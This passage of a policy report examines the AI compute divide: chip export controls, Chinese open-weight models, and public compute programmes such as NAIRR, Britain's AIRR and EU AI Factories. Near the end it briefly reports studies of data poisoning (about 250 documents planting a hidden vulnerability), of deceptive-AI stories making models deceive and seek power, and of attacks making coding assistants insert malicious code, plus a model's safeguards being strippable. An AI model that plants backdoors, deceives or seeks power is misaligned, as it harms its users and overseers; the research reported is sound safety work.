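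The claim that the chip controls pushed Chinese developers toward efficiency is plausible but harder to prove. These developers have put much work into quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. A model with 4-bit parameters needs a quarter of the memory of one with 16-bit parameters. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* credits Alibaba and Moonshot with such work and calls it more central to Chinese laboratories than to American ones, "largely out of necessity". But American companies also work on quantization.

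An ordinary shortage of money can have the same effect as an export control. Ai2, the Seattle nonprofit, can buy any chip it can afford. Stanford HAI reports that Ai2's OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, mainly because Ai2 chose the training data carefully. *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that benchmark scores rose after successive chip restrictions, but this doesn't prove that the restrictions caused the rise. The abstract mentions no comparison group, and scores were rising almost everywhere.

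Open release is the least supported part of the argument. Mint suggests that a company with too few chips to serve its customers can publish its model's weights and let others run the model. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the innovations that Chinese companies have shared, though Hugging Face's business depends on open models.

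A lack of chips was probably not the main reason Chinese companies released open-weight models, since developers with better access to chips released them too. Alibaba, one of China's best-supplied developers, published more than 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family, and Meta released its Llama models without facing any export control. Chinese companies also had other reasons to publish. The government was promoting open source in its five-year plan before the October 2022 chip controls, and newcomers everywhere give software away to win users from established rivals. Scarcity may have strengthened these motives.

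### Why a few companies reveal little about universities

DeepSeek and Moonshot are known because they succeeded, but nobody has counted the Chinese groups that abandoned a project for lack of chips. The successful companies could also get around the controls in ways that a university department can't. Liang had 10,000 A100s, while a typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' international survey could use four GPUs. A professor can't sign a $150 million contract in Indonesia and probably has no staff to apply for an American licence.

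Licensing records also suggest that large companies get priority. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. Tencent and Alibaba accounted for 225,000 of them, about a quarter. None had shipped by then, so approval didn't guarantee supply even for large companies.

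The few figures on Chinese universities cover purchases made outside the rules. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found in government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Princeton bought more than five times as many in one order. The true number for China is almost certainly higher, because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry, so they are a poor guide to ordinary computer science departments. The figures also don't show how many other institutions tried to buy chips and failed.

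Chinese companies may have helped academics make up for part of the computing power they lost. A department that can't train a large model can download Qwen or DeepSeek and fine-tune it on a few older GPUs. It might also use a company's machines through a joint project. This would keep publication counts high while making universities more dependent on industry, so high national counts don't rule out a wider compute gap between Chinese universities and companies. The prediction that universities lose more of their supply than large companies do is untested, but it is still the more likely outcome because many ways around the controls require money.

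### Foreign users of Chinese open weights

Researchers and companies outside China now build on Chinese open models too. Meta's Llama was the most common choice in the papers from 2022 to 2024 that Hao and colleagues examined. Jin and colleagues, whose data extend later, find that American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open models in titles and abstracts at broadly similar rates. These models rarely appear in American patents, perhaps because companies' lawyers prefer not to name them.

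Open-weight models are widely used commercially. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of American usage there went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The share is probably lower among businesses in general, because OpenRouter's customers shop around. But the data exclude anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines, as many universities do.

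Chip controls on China can affect a laboratory in Ohio or Nairobi that builds on Chinese models. Existing models stay available, but if Moonshot releases a new Kimi model every twelve months instead of every six, everyone who builds on Kimi waits longer for the next one. The harm is greatest for groups with little money, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. It would shrink if American or European developers released equally good open-weight models.

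Rules about the models themselves are a second threat. On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a joint report through the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). They found that American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models because these are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and no American open-weight model competes at that price. They accused Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation and described open release as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent.

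The chairs' most concrete worry is hacking. An American developer had reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, and the chairs noted that anyone could strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. This is a serious argument against releasing such a model, but a weaker one for stopping American firms from using it, since attackers can download it anyway. Uren finds the chairs vague about the danger to the firms themselves.

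They made twelve recommendations. As Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, and Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* summarise them, the government should:

- support an American open-weight programme
- keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure
- stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending them on such models
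- set standards for tracing which models a product contains

A ban in contract work could affect universities that do research under contract for a federal agency. It probably wouldn't cover most academic projects, because research grants are a different legal instrument, though a cautious university might apply the same policy to all its research. An American open-weight programme could help academics more than the bans hurt them, but only if it produced models as good as the ones they use now. The recommendations need new sponsors because Democrats take control of the House in January.

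The companies in the inquiry defended their use of Chinese models mostly on practical grounds. Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models gave it "limited flexibility". It had said in July that it relied overwhelmingly on American models and ran a few Chinese ones only through approved American providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. OrissaPOST's *Congressional committees probe DoorDash's use of Chinese AI model* reports that DoorDash sends harder code-review tasks to an American model and simpler ones to Kimi K2.6, and that the company reported better results at lower cost than with its previous system. DoorDash also told the committees that it treats all model output as untrusted. Anysphere, which built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, declined to comment to CNBC.

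The companies were explaining their own purchases, and they could pay for alternatives. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told CNBC that the administration might hesitate to act for fear of hurting start-ups that rely on Chinese models. University researchers have at least as much to lose. The committees consulted some academics in closed meetings, but only the companies' replies are on the public record.

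Beijing could also cut off the supply of Chinese open-weight models. The chairs cite reports that China has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Those terms probably wouldn't apply to academics, but a decision to stop publishing weights would affect them as much as anyone.

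## The US National AI Research Resource

Public compute is the main remedy available for the compute divide, and the best-known American version is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). It gives researchers and teachers free use of computers, AI models, data and software. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, leads it. NAIRR has no supercomputer of its own, so it allocates time on machines that the government already pays for, along with whatever companies donate.

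### From a plan to a pilot

Congress ordered a plan for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and a task force delivered it in January 2023. The task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, most of it on computing and other resources. At 2026 rental prices, that sum would pay for 70 to 130 training runs of 10^25 FLOP. Congress never provided it. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (June 2025) still described NAIRR as neither fully authorised nor funded.

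A smaller pilot of the National AI Research Resource came out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to MeriTalk. The order therefore combined computing for researchers with reporting duties for the largest developers. NSF launched the pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations, as it announced in *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*.

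The reporting requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order, but an NSF spokesman told FedScoop afterwards that the pilot was still running. The Trump administration's AI plan later recommended an operations centre to make NAIRR permanent. Public computing for researchers can evidently keep political support without a compute threshold.

### Who supplies the computing and who may apply

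*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five federally supported systems with a total of 1,360 H100-class chips. The largest are Vista in Texas, with 608, and DeltaAI in Illinois, with 456. Older Nvidia chips on the list add the equivalent of roughly 400 more, based on rated speed. In January 2026, IBM, Microsoft and the GPU rental company Voltage Park were offering cloud computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic were offering access to their models.

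Applicants can come from universities, nonprofits and government bodies, and from start-ups and small businesses that hold federal grants, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. Only a few resources require US citizenship, but everyone on the project must work through a US-based organisation. They also need an institutional email address. These conditions suit a university laboratory, but they exclude the hobbyists on r/LocalLLaMA and would be awkward for an international volunteer project like BigScience.

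A research team submits a proposal of up to three pages. At least two reviewers assess whether the method is feasible, whether the team is ready to start and whether it has justified the hours it wants. A committee then matches successful projects to machines, and may give a team less than it requested or a different system. This can take three months, and setting up accounts takes another one to three weeks. The team has twelve months to use its allocation and must make the results public.

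Many proposals fail because of how they calculate the computing time they need. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) warn applicants to show how they estimated the hours for their experiments and to prove that they have worked at a similar scale before. These requirements favour groups that already have chips to test on. To address this, NSF offers a start-up track that provides a small allocation on one system for up to three months, with a decision within two weeks.

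### What a project receives

NSF doesn't appear to have published a median award, so the size of a typical one has to be estimated from individual awards. According to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on Lonestar, a Texas system with A100 chips. An A100 has about a third of an H100's rated speed, so the award equals about 1,600 H100-hours if the hours were for single chips, or about 6,300 if they were for machines with four chips each. Across both cases, the award was worth between $4,500 and $33,000 at 2026 prices.

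A larger sample request, which Michael and Middelkoop rate as excellent, is for about 200 training runs split between GPUs and another type of AI chip. The GPU part comes to 50,000 A100-hours, which equals about 16,000 H100-hours, or $44,000 to $82,000. A group with four H100s would have to run them continuously for five and a half months to do the same work. The request is a teaching example, not an award, but it gives an idea of what reviewers consider reasonable.

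The 1,360 newest chips can supply about 12 million H100-hours a year. NSF has added roughly 300 projects a year, so splitting those hours evenly would give each project about 40,000. The actual average must be well below that, because the same systems also serve many scientists outside NAIRR.

Some projects need no chips. Another sample request, for example, is for about $16,000 worth of OpenAI tokens, enough to run a chatbot for a year on a data website with a million monthly visitors.

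### One large model or many small projects

Suppose NAIRR had all 1,360 chips to itself for a year:

| Project | H100-hours each | Number that 12 million H100-hours would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 3 to 4 | About 3.5 million |
| Training Pythia-1B | 768 | About 15,600 |
| GPU part of the sample request | 16,000 | About 750 |
| One run of 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | About 170 |
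| Apertus 70B | 4.5 million | Two or three |
| One run of 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | One, with 5 million hours to spare |
| One run of 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | A sixth of one |

A single run at the EU's upper threshold would therefore take all the chips for seven months. In practice, the chips couldn't be used together for one run because they are in five separate systems. The same run on Vista alone would take about sixteen months.

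NAIRR has handed out much less than this. CSET estimated that projects had received about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP by mid-2024, counting only hours assigned to particular machines and assuming that chips ran at full rated speed. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, the total for all projects is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as Ai2 used to train Olmo 3 32B.

CSET estimated that the pilot originally had the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, more than it has today. But 87.5% of that capacity came from Summit, an ageing supercomputer in Tennessee that was due to close that October and was available to NAIRR projects only part of the time. Without Summit, the pilot had the equivalent of about 600 H100s. Capacity has since more than doubled from that level, but the leading developers' training runs have grown much faster. NAIRR's newest chips number less than 0.4% of the H100s that Meta alone planned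 to buy in 2024.

The usual defence of the NAIRR is that small allocations matter most. This seems right for most academics, since a pool of this size can support hundreds of projects that need only about four GPUs each. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes projects that needed far less compute than a frontier training run. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette studied whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code without the user noticing. A Cornell team used a start-up allocation to build a test in which models tie and untie virtual knots, and presented it at NeurIPS.

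But small projects usually need an existing model to start from. A training run like Olmo 3's, at 1.4 million H100-hours, would use as much of the pool as about 90 projects the size of the sample request, and thousands of groups could then build on the resulting model. Whether that is a better use of the hours depends on how many good open models already exist. The case for it would be stronger if Congress restricted Chinese models or Beijing stopped releasing them. For now, NSF supports this kind of work separately, through its project with Nvidia and Ai2. NAIRR can't do much of it at its present size, and *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025), an NSF presentation, suggests that researchers may have to form consortia for the largest projects.

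### What the results show

The pilot has grown quickly. Antypas counted 350 approved projects in April 2025. By September 2026, NSF was reporting more than 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners, and the San Diego Supercomputer Center was reporting about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states.

These output figures show that people want the computing and that NSF can deliver it, but not how many applicants received none. Antypas's slides list more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects, but the acceptance rate can't be calculated from these numbers because some requests were probably still under review. No refusal rate or comparison of hours requested with hours granted seems to be public.

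Canada publishes how much of the computing time requested on its national systems is granted. In its 2025 competition, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) received 702 projects and granted 84% of the CPU time they requested but only 31% of the GPU capacity. These percentages are better evidence of scarcity than success stories are. NSF could produce the same figures from its application forms, which already require applicants to state the hours they are requesting.

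Coverage of all 50 states is also weak evidence of a wide spread among institutions, since one award to each state's main university would be enough. OpenMined, a nonprofit that donates privacy software to NAIRR, writes in *Two Years In* that under-resourced institutions are only a fraction of NAIRR's users, but it gives no number. CSET based its estimate on NAIRR's online list of every project leader's university and allocation. A researcher could use the same list to work out whether research-intensive universities dominate NAIRR as they do other national computing systems.

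An award also does not guarantee that researchers will use the resource. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to AI, including NAIRR. Seven reported no measure of use or results beyond the number of awards. Lavinda, a chemist, also describes asking a university whether her team could use a free workspace from an AI company, as the university's policy required. Eighteen days later, she had a ticket number but no answer. This is a single case and involved a company's programme rather than NAIRR, but donated model access could run into the same problem.

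Nothing published shows that NAIRR has narrowed the compute divide. It almost certainly hasn't narrowed the gap with the leading companies, whose computing has grown much faster. It may have narrowed the gap for particular laboratories, since 16,000 H100-hours is a lot for a department with four GPUs. NSF believes that many projects would have been difficult or impossible without NAIRR, which is plausible but hard to judge without knowing what rejected applicants did instead. A fair test would compare the output of teams that narrowly won an allocation with that of teams that narrowly missed one over the following two years.

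### An operations centre that can't buy chips

On 1 September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it and the Texas Advanced Computing Center would run a permanent operations centre for NAIRR. NSF is providing $35 million over five years. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the centre will build a single national website for requesting resources, coordinate the suppliers, train and support users, and gradually take over the pilot's work.

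The centre may not spend any of the money on computing for researchers. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for proposals, rules out buying or operating the hardware that researchers' projects run on. The centre may run only supporting equipment, and it can't hold competitions to choose and fund new suppliers. If NSF had let it spend all $35 million on renting H100s, it could have paid for one run of 10^25 FLOP, or nearly two at the lower 2026 price.

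Helping people find and use the chips is worthwhile, but any extra capacity has to come from elsewhere. The most likely source is the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a supercomputing project in Texas with about $457 million in funding. NSF expects it to open in the 2027 budget year. The Texas centre's director says the facility will provide the computing NAIRR users need for large projects. But it will serve every branch of science, and NAIRR's share is not yet clear.

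The centre must also decide how to measure success. NSF's suggestions include the number of users, the states reached, patents, start-ups and the share of papers at top AI conferences that acknowledge NAIRR. All of these could rise even as the gap between academics and companies widened. Measuring that gap would require comparing what academics can use with what companies use, or at least reporting how much demand goes unmet. NSF has allowed for a separate evaluator, who could do this.

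### Regional hubs

NSF's newest programme also relies on others to provide the chips. In August 2026 it announced $100 million for state and regional AI hubs, groups of universities working with state governments, companies and charities. NSF expects to make ten awards, each typically between $4 million and $12 million over five years, with no more than one per state or region, according to its *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026). NSF will pay for coordination, technical staff, and training for teachers and students. The partners must fund all the computing and show that they have the machines or are acquiring them. The first proposals were due on 4 November.

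Paying for staff meets a need, since researchers in CSET's survey more often wanted to hire people than to buy compute. The offer might also persuade a state legislature to pay for a machine it would otherwise have put off. OpenMined cites New York's Empire AI as the leading example of what a state can do.

A region with no rich donor and no willing legislature can't qualify, and these tend to be the places where researchers already have the least. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that median spending on computing research was $6.1 million at research-intensive universities in states that win little federal research money, compared with $14.9 million at those in other states. NSF also expects to give bigger awards to hubs with more computing and more people to serve, so the best-equipped regions may get the most help. It does ask applicants to show how they will reach small colleges,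 and it offers planning grants to regions that aren't ready, though those grants won't pay for chips either.

### Reliance on company donations

Companies have pledged substantial support to the NAIRR pilot. Nvidia pledged $30 million in technology over two years, according to NVIDIA's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*. In *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, Voltage Park promised a million H100-hours, worth $2.8 million to $5.2 million. This is slightly more than the total computing that CSET found projects had received by mid-2024, about 900,000 H100-hours. By the end of March 2025, companies were supporting 172 projects and federal agencies 266, with some projects supported by both. The largest awards involved either industry or the Department of Energy.

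Donors can also stop giving. Michael and Middelkoop's slides from September 2025 list the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". The services were still paused in January 2026, and H100s sold out on the open market soon afterwards. The slides give no reason for the pause, but companies have more incentive to stop donating chips when they are scarce, because they give up more by donating them. That is also when researchers find chips hardest to afford.

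Donations could also compromise researchers' independence. The committee that matches projects to machines includes representatives of every supplier, so a company may see a proposal to look for flaws in its own products. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the private partners. That protects a team working on downloaded weights, but not one that needs access to the company's closed model. No one has reported a donor blocking research that might embarrass it, and NAIRR's small size makes such interference unlikely.

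Antypas defends the partnership by arguing that it offers a much richer range of resources than the government could alone. This is plainly true of closed models, which no public supercomputer can provide. The pilot also grew despite the pauses. NSF counted over 400 teams and educators in September 2025 and about twice as many a year later. But these counts don't show how much computing each team received. If the donated hours fell while the number of teams doubled, the average allocation may well have shrunk.

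### The CREATE AI Act and yearly funding

Congress has still not passed a law establishing NAIRR. NSF pays for it from a budget that Congress sets each year, and the operations centre's funding depends on NAIRR's priorities, the centre's performance and the money available. NSF's budget is already tight. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 budget year, although its total funding held steady. NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027. ACCESS allocates time on NSF's research computers, including some that NAIRR uses. Laboratories can use NAIRR for one-year projects, but its uncertain funding makes it unwise to plan a five-year research programme around it.

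The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law. Members of both parties have introduced versions of it since July 2023. The House Science Committee approved one in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it never became law. The committee approved the current House bill, H.R. 2385, on 25 June 2026 (Govly, *Full Committee Markup of Artificial Intelligence Bills*, 2026). A Senate version, S. 4441, went to committee in April.

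Establishing NAIRR in law would make it harder for a later administration to close, but wouldn't necessarily bring it more chips. According to MeriTalk, the House bill relies on donations from federal agencies and industry instead of new federal money. The bill would therefore make permanent the dependence on donations that critics object to, though its supporters can reasonably answer that an earlier bill requiring billions of dollars did not pass.

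Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, said in September that the separate bills in his AI package could be combined and put to a House vote in December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of them had reached the House floor by then. A combined bill could pair the FRONTIER Act's duties with a permanent NAIRR, but the computing itself would have no guaranteed funding, as with CalCompute in SB 1047. If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its term ends in early January, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

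## Public computing in Britain, the European Union and US states

Britain bought new machines for its AI Research Resource (AIRR), a set of publicly funded AI supercomputers, whereas NAIRR shares out machines that other bodies pay for. The British government has paid for a formal evaluation of AIRR.

### Britain's machines and who can use them

Most of AIRR's capacity is in Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine at the University of Bristol. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the government's guide for applicants. If each counts as one H100, the machine can supply about 48 million H100-hours a year, four times what the newest chips on NAIRR's list can supply. A run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy the whole machine for nearly eight weeks. Cambridge had a smaller machine, Dawn, with 1,024 Intel chips, until Zenith replaced it in October 2026.

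This capacity is recent. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister told Parliament that British researchers had early access to only about 400 of Dawn's chips in July 2024. Isambard-AI opened fully a year later.

Researchers and companies apply through separate routes:

| Route | Open to | GPU-hours | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 | Three months |
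| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | Three months |
| Innovator (closed in January 2026) | Larger teams from universities, companies and other organisations | 50,000 to 150,000 | Six months |

A full Gateway award is worth $28,000 to $52,000 at 2026 prices. A group with four H100s would need three and a half months to do the computing it covers. The largest Innovator award is enough to train one model with about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the EU's lower threshold.

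In its call for Gateway applications, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, the national research funder UKRI promises a light review by one member of staff and access about a month after an application. NAIRR's main route can take three months or more. Unlike universities, companies face a limit on the free computing, which may cover up to 70% of the cost of a small firm's feasibility study but only 25% of the cost of a large firm's experimental development.

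The government has promised to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030. *UK public-sector AI compute*, a website that tracks the plan, puts the target at 420 AI-exaflops, a measure based on low-precision arithmetic. That equals about 106,000 H100s, less than a third of the number Meta alone planned to buy in 2024. Twentyfold growth over five years is about 1.8-fold a year, which is faster than the 1.4-fold yearly gain that a laboratory with a fixed budget has had from falling prices. But the compute used in the leading training runs grows fivefold a year, so researchers who rely on AIRR will fall further behind the largest developers even if the government keeps its promise.

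### What the evaluation found

The British government hired the consultancy London Economics in February 2025, for about £265,000, to evaluate the AI Research Resource (AIRR). According to Contracts Finder (2025), the official register of public contracts, the evaluation was meant to establish whether AIRR had improved access to compute and so led to more scientific output, a more skilled workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI. The science ministry's order form, *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource* (DSIT, 2025), lists interviews, focus groups and quasi-experimental methods among the work the supplier may do, but it does not show which of these London Economics used.

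The results came out in November 2026. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that London Economics called the speed of AIRR's set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 institutions. The vast majority of users surveyed said the benefits outweighed the time and resources needed to get access. About two-fifths said AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services.

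A survey of users is a good way to learn whether a service works, because they would notice unbearable queues or broken software, and most of these users evidently found the effort worthwhile. But it doesn't reliably measure what the service changed, mainly because, like NAIRR's results, it doesn't show what users would have done without the computing. Respondents also had a reason to answer generously, since they had all received something valuable for free and many will want more. And "new innovations" can mean anything from a commercial product to a slightly better algorithm.

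AIRR's way of choosing projects could fill that gap. UKRI sorts Gateway applications into three tiers every two weeks. When there isn't enough computing for everyone in the top tier, it chooses partly at random, with priority for people who have never used AIRR, and it may do the same in the middle tier. In such a draw, successful and unsuccessful applicants from the same tier with the same experience of AIRR should differ only by luck. An evaluator could follow both groups for two years and compare their papers, models and later grants. The result would apply only to small awards, and the unsuccessful applicants would have to agree to answer questions, but it would be much stronger evidence than a survey of users.

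The count of 43 universities, out of well over a hundred in Britain, doesn't show how evenly the computing was spread. Five or six large universities could have taken most of it. NAIRR's coverage of all 50 states has the same limitation.

A companion report estimates that Britain's public investments in AI compute return £6 for every £1 spent. London Economics had separately won a £214,000 contract to develop a framework for valuing such investments, according to Contracts Finder. Its *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026) puts the return on that older machine at £8.30 per £1. ARCHER2 had been in use for five years but Isambard-AI for little more than one, so most of the £6 must be a forecast. The £6 figure also doesn't measure the compute divide, because a start-up that profits from using public chips raises the national return without giving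 any university more computing.

### Whether the machines are full

London Economics found that there was enough capacity during the period it studied, but warned that demand was starting to look "constrained by system capacity". It pointed in particular to Sovereign AI, a government-backed fund that invests in start-ups and gives them time on the same machines.

The warning looks justified. When the fund invited start-ups to apply for computing, over 200 of them asked for more than 67 million GPU-hours within three months, according to *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an employee of a company that sells computing. That is more than Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Applicants have an incentive to ask for more free computing than they need, but granting even a third of the request would use nearly half of the machine's annual capacity.

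The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* describes heavier use than the evaluation does, with about 1,000 projects, more than 4,000 users and too many applicants in every call. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the university counts companies and public bodies as well as universities, and its figures run to the summer of 2026. A call can also attract too many applicants while chips stand idle, if the operators release hours cautiously. For academics, it matters more that start-ups now compete for the same chips. Counting the hours that go to each group, rather than the number of projects, would show whether universities are losing ground.

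### A very large estimate of demand

The government also commissioned Technopolis, another consultancy, to study future demand for compute. As Salmon summarises it, Britain now needs 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. National facilities meet around 15% of current demand.

These totals are very hard to believe. Supplying 33 to 40 billion hours a year would take 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s running without a break. All the leading American AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks hold the equivalent of 4.1 million. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 2.6 to 3.2 gigawatts, while all of Britain's data centres have a capacity of about 1.6 gigawatts, according to Computer Weekly's *Data dive*. Renting them would cost roughly $90 billion to $110 billion a year even at the lower 2026 price.

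The total for 2031 would require about 126 million H100s drawing 88 gigawatts. TechRadar's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* puts Britain's electricity capacity at 45 gigawatts. Chips will be more efficient by then, but even with a tenfold improvement in efficiency, demand would be nearly 9 gigawatts. Data centres that exist or have planning permission will provide 4.9 gigawatts by 2030.

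Fifteen per cent of 33 billion hours is about 5 billion, a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply. British users rent a lot of computing abroad, so total demand can exceed the capacity of British data centres, but the 15% refers to national facilities, which are in Britain. A total of around 320 million hours would be much more consistent with their capacity. Either the estimate describes the computing people would like to have instead of what they use, or the 15% is a share of survey answers and not of hours, or the units are wrong. The predicted growth, about thirtyfold in five years, is more plausible than the starting point because it amounts to doubling every year.

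The study's recruitment method adds to the doubt. Its questionnaire, Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, asks for one reply per organisation or research group and invites recipients to pass it on to a colleague. The trade body techUK also published an open invitation in its *Call for input*. Anyone with a strong interest in more public computing could therefore answer, and a university might send one reply or many. Technopolis notes that users of national facilities are probably over-represented, so the survey's finding that these facilities account for just under a third of academic use is likely to be too high. Almost half of all users reported working on local or private clusters.

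Technopolis also counted papers that refer to AI over five years. The number grew fastest in the arts and humanities, rising more than 200% from a low base. A historian who writes about chatbots may need no GPUs, so this growth is better evidence of interest in AI than of demand for chips.

### New York built a machine, and California planned one

Empire AI is a consortium of ten universities and research institutions in New York State with more than $500 million in public and private funding. Its first computer, Alpha, started running in 2024 with money from the Simons Foundation, a charity that funds science, and has supported more than 130 projects. The second, Beta, is now running at the state university's Buffalo campus. It cost $40 million and has eleven times Alpha's training capacity, according to an announcement by Governor Kathy Hochul on EIN Presswire. More than 300 projects were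 waiting to use it. The full-scale centre, Gamma, is due by the end of 2027.

Hochul calls Beta the most powerful academic AI research computer in the country, but the announcement does not give the number of chips. At 2025 prices, $40 million would have bought about 1,300 H100s, which is roughly the number of NAIRR's newest chips combined and a lot for ten institutions. Empire AI's members include the state and city university systems, Columbia, Cornell and New York University, so it covers a large share of the state's researchers. It leaves out small private colleges such as Vassar, whose staff would need a partner at a member institution or an award from NAIRR.

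California's SB 53, a 2025 law that imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, also revived CalCompute, a public computing cluster proposed in the vetoed SB 1047. The law creates a consortium to design the cluster, preferably within the University of California, and gives it until 1 January 2027 to report to the legislature. As in SB 1047, even the design work can proceed only if the legislature funds it, whereas the duties on developers apply regardless.

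Pairing a threshold with a public cluster hasn't gotten computing to researchers so far. It is also hard to credit CalCompute with getting the threshold passed, because both SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and SB 53, which he signed, included it. The bills differed mainly in the duties they imposed. New York announced Empire AI in January 2024, well before its legislature passed the RAISE Act, and had a computer running the same year. Two states are too few to prove that separate laws work better, and New York also had a rich donor and a governor who championed the project.

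### The EU's AI Factories

The European Union runs its public supercomputers through EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries. Since December 2024, EuroHPC has selected 19 "AI Factories", which combine an AI supercomputer with technical support, training and help with data. They are mainly meant for industry. Start-ups and small companies can get free computing time, with up to 5,000 GPU-hours for beginners and more than 50,000 for large projects. Universities apply through separate scientific calls.

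The limits on individual awards don't show how computing time is divided between universities and companies, because that depends on how many of each EuroHPC approves. EuroHPC also allocates only the EU's share of each machine, which is proportional to what the EU paid and usually no more than half. The host country allocates the rest under its own rules. A Finnish university may therefore get most of its computing time from Finland's share, which wouldn't appear in any EU total. Comparing universities with companies would require EuroHPC and the host countries to publish the hours they grant to each.

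The largest of these machines change what is technically possible for European academics. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in twelve days and 10^26, the American threshold, in about four months. JUPITER serves climate scientists, physicists and many others, so nobody is likely to reserve all of it for one model. Priorities for using the machines now limit such a run in Europe as much as hardware does.

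### What researchers have made with public machines

Projects on Isambard-AI vary enormously in size. University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* gives the computing used for several of them. In the table below, each GPU-hour counts as one H100-hour, and Apertus is added for comparison:

| Project | GPU-hours | Value at 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a weather model to map British air pollution (Manchester) | 384 | $1,100 to $2,000 |
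| More than 600 financial forecasting models (Manchester and UCL) | 50,000 | $140,000 to $260,000 |
| Models that recognise human actions in video (Bristol) | 180,000 | $500,000 to $930,000 |
| UK-LLM, language models for Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and other languages (UCL) | Over 500,000 | Over $1.4 million |
| Pleiades 2, a medical model (the company Prima Mente) | 1 million | $2.8 million to $5.2 million |
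| Apertus 70B, if trained again | 8.8 million | $25 million to $46 million |

The air pollution project could have run on an ordinary university server. The other projects in the table would have been very difficult for a group with four GPUs, which would have needed more than fourteen years for UK-LLM's share alone.

Some of the most useful work was controlled experiments on how training shapes a model. Geodesic Research, working with the government's AI Security Institute, trained language models from scratch on text that included invented stories about AI. Stories of deceptive AI made the models more likely to deceive and seek power, while stories of well-behaved AI made them less likely to, even when those stories were only 0.1% of the data. In another study, the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attacker could plant a hidden vulnerability in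 a model with about 250 malicious documents, almost regardless of the model's size. Establishing this required training models of several sizes on known data.

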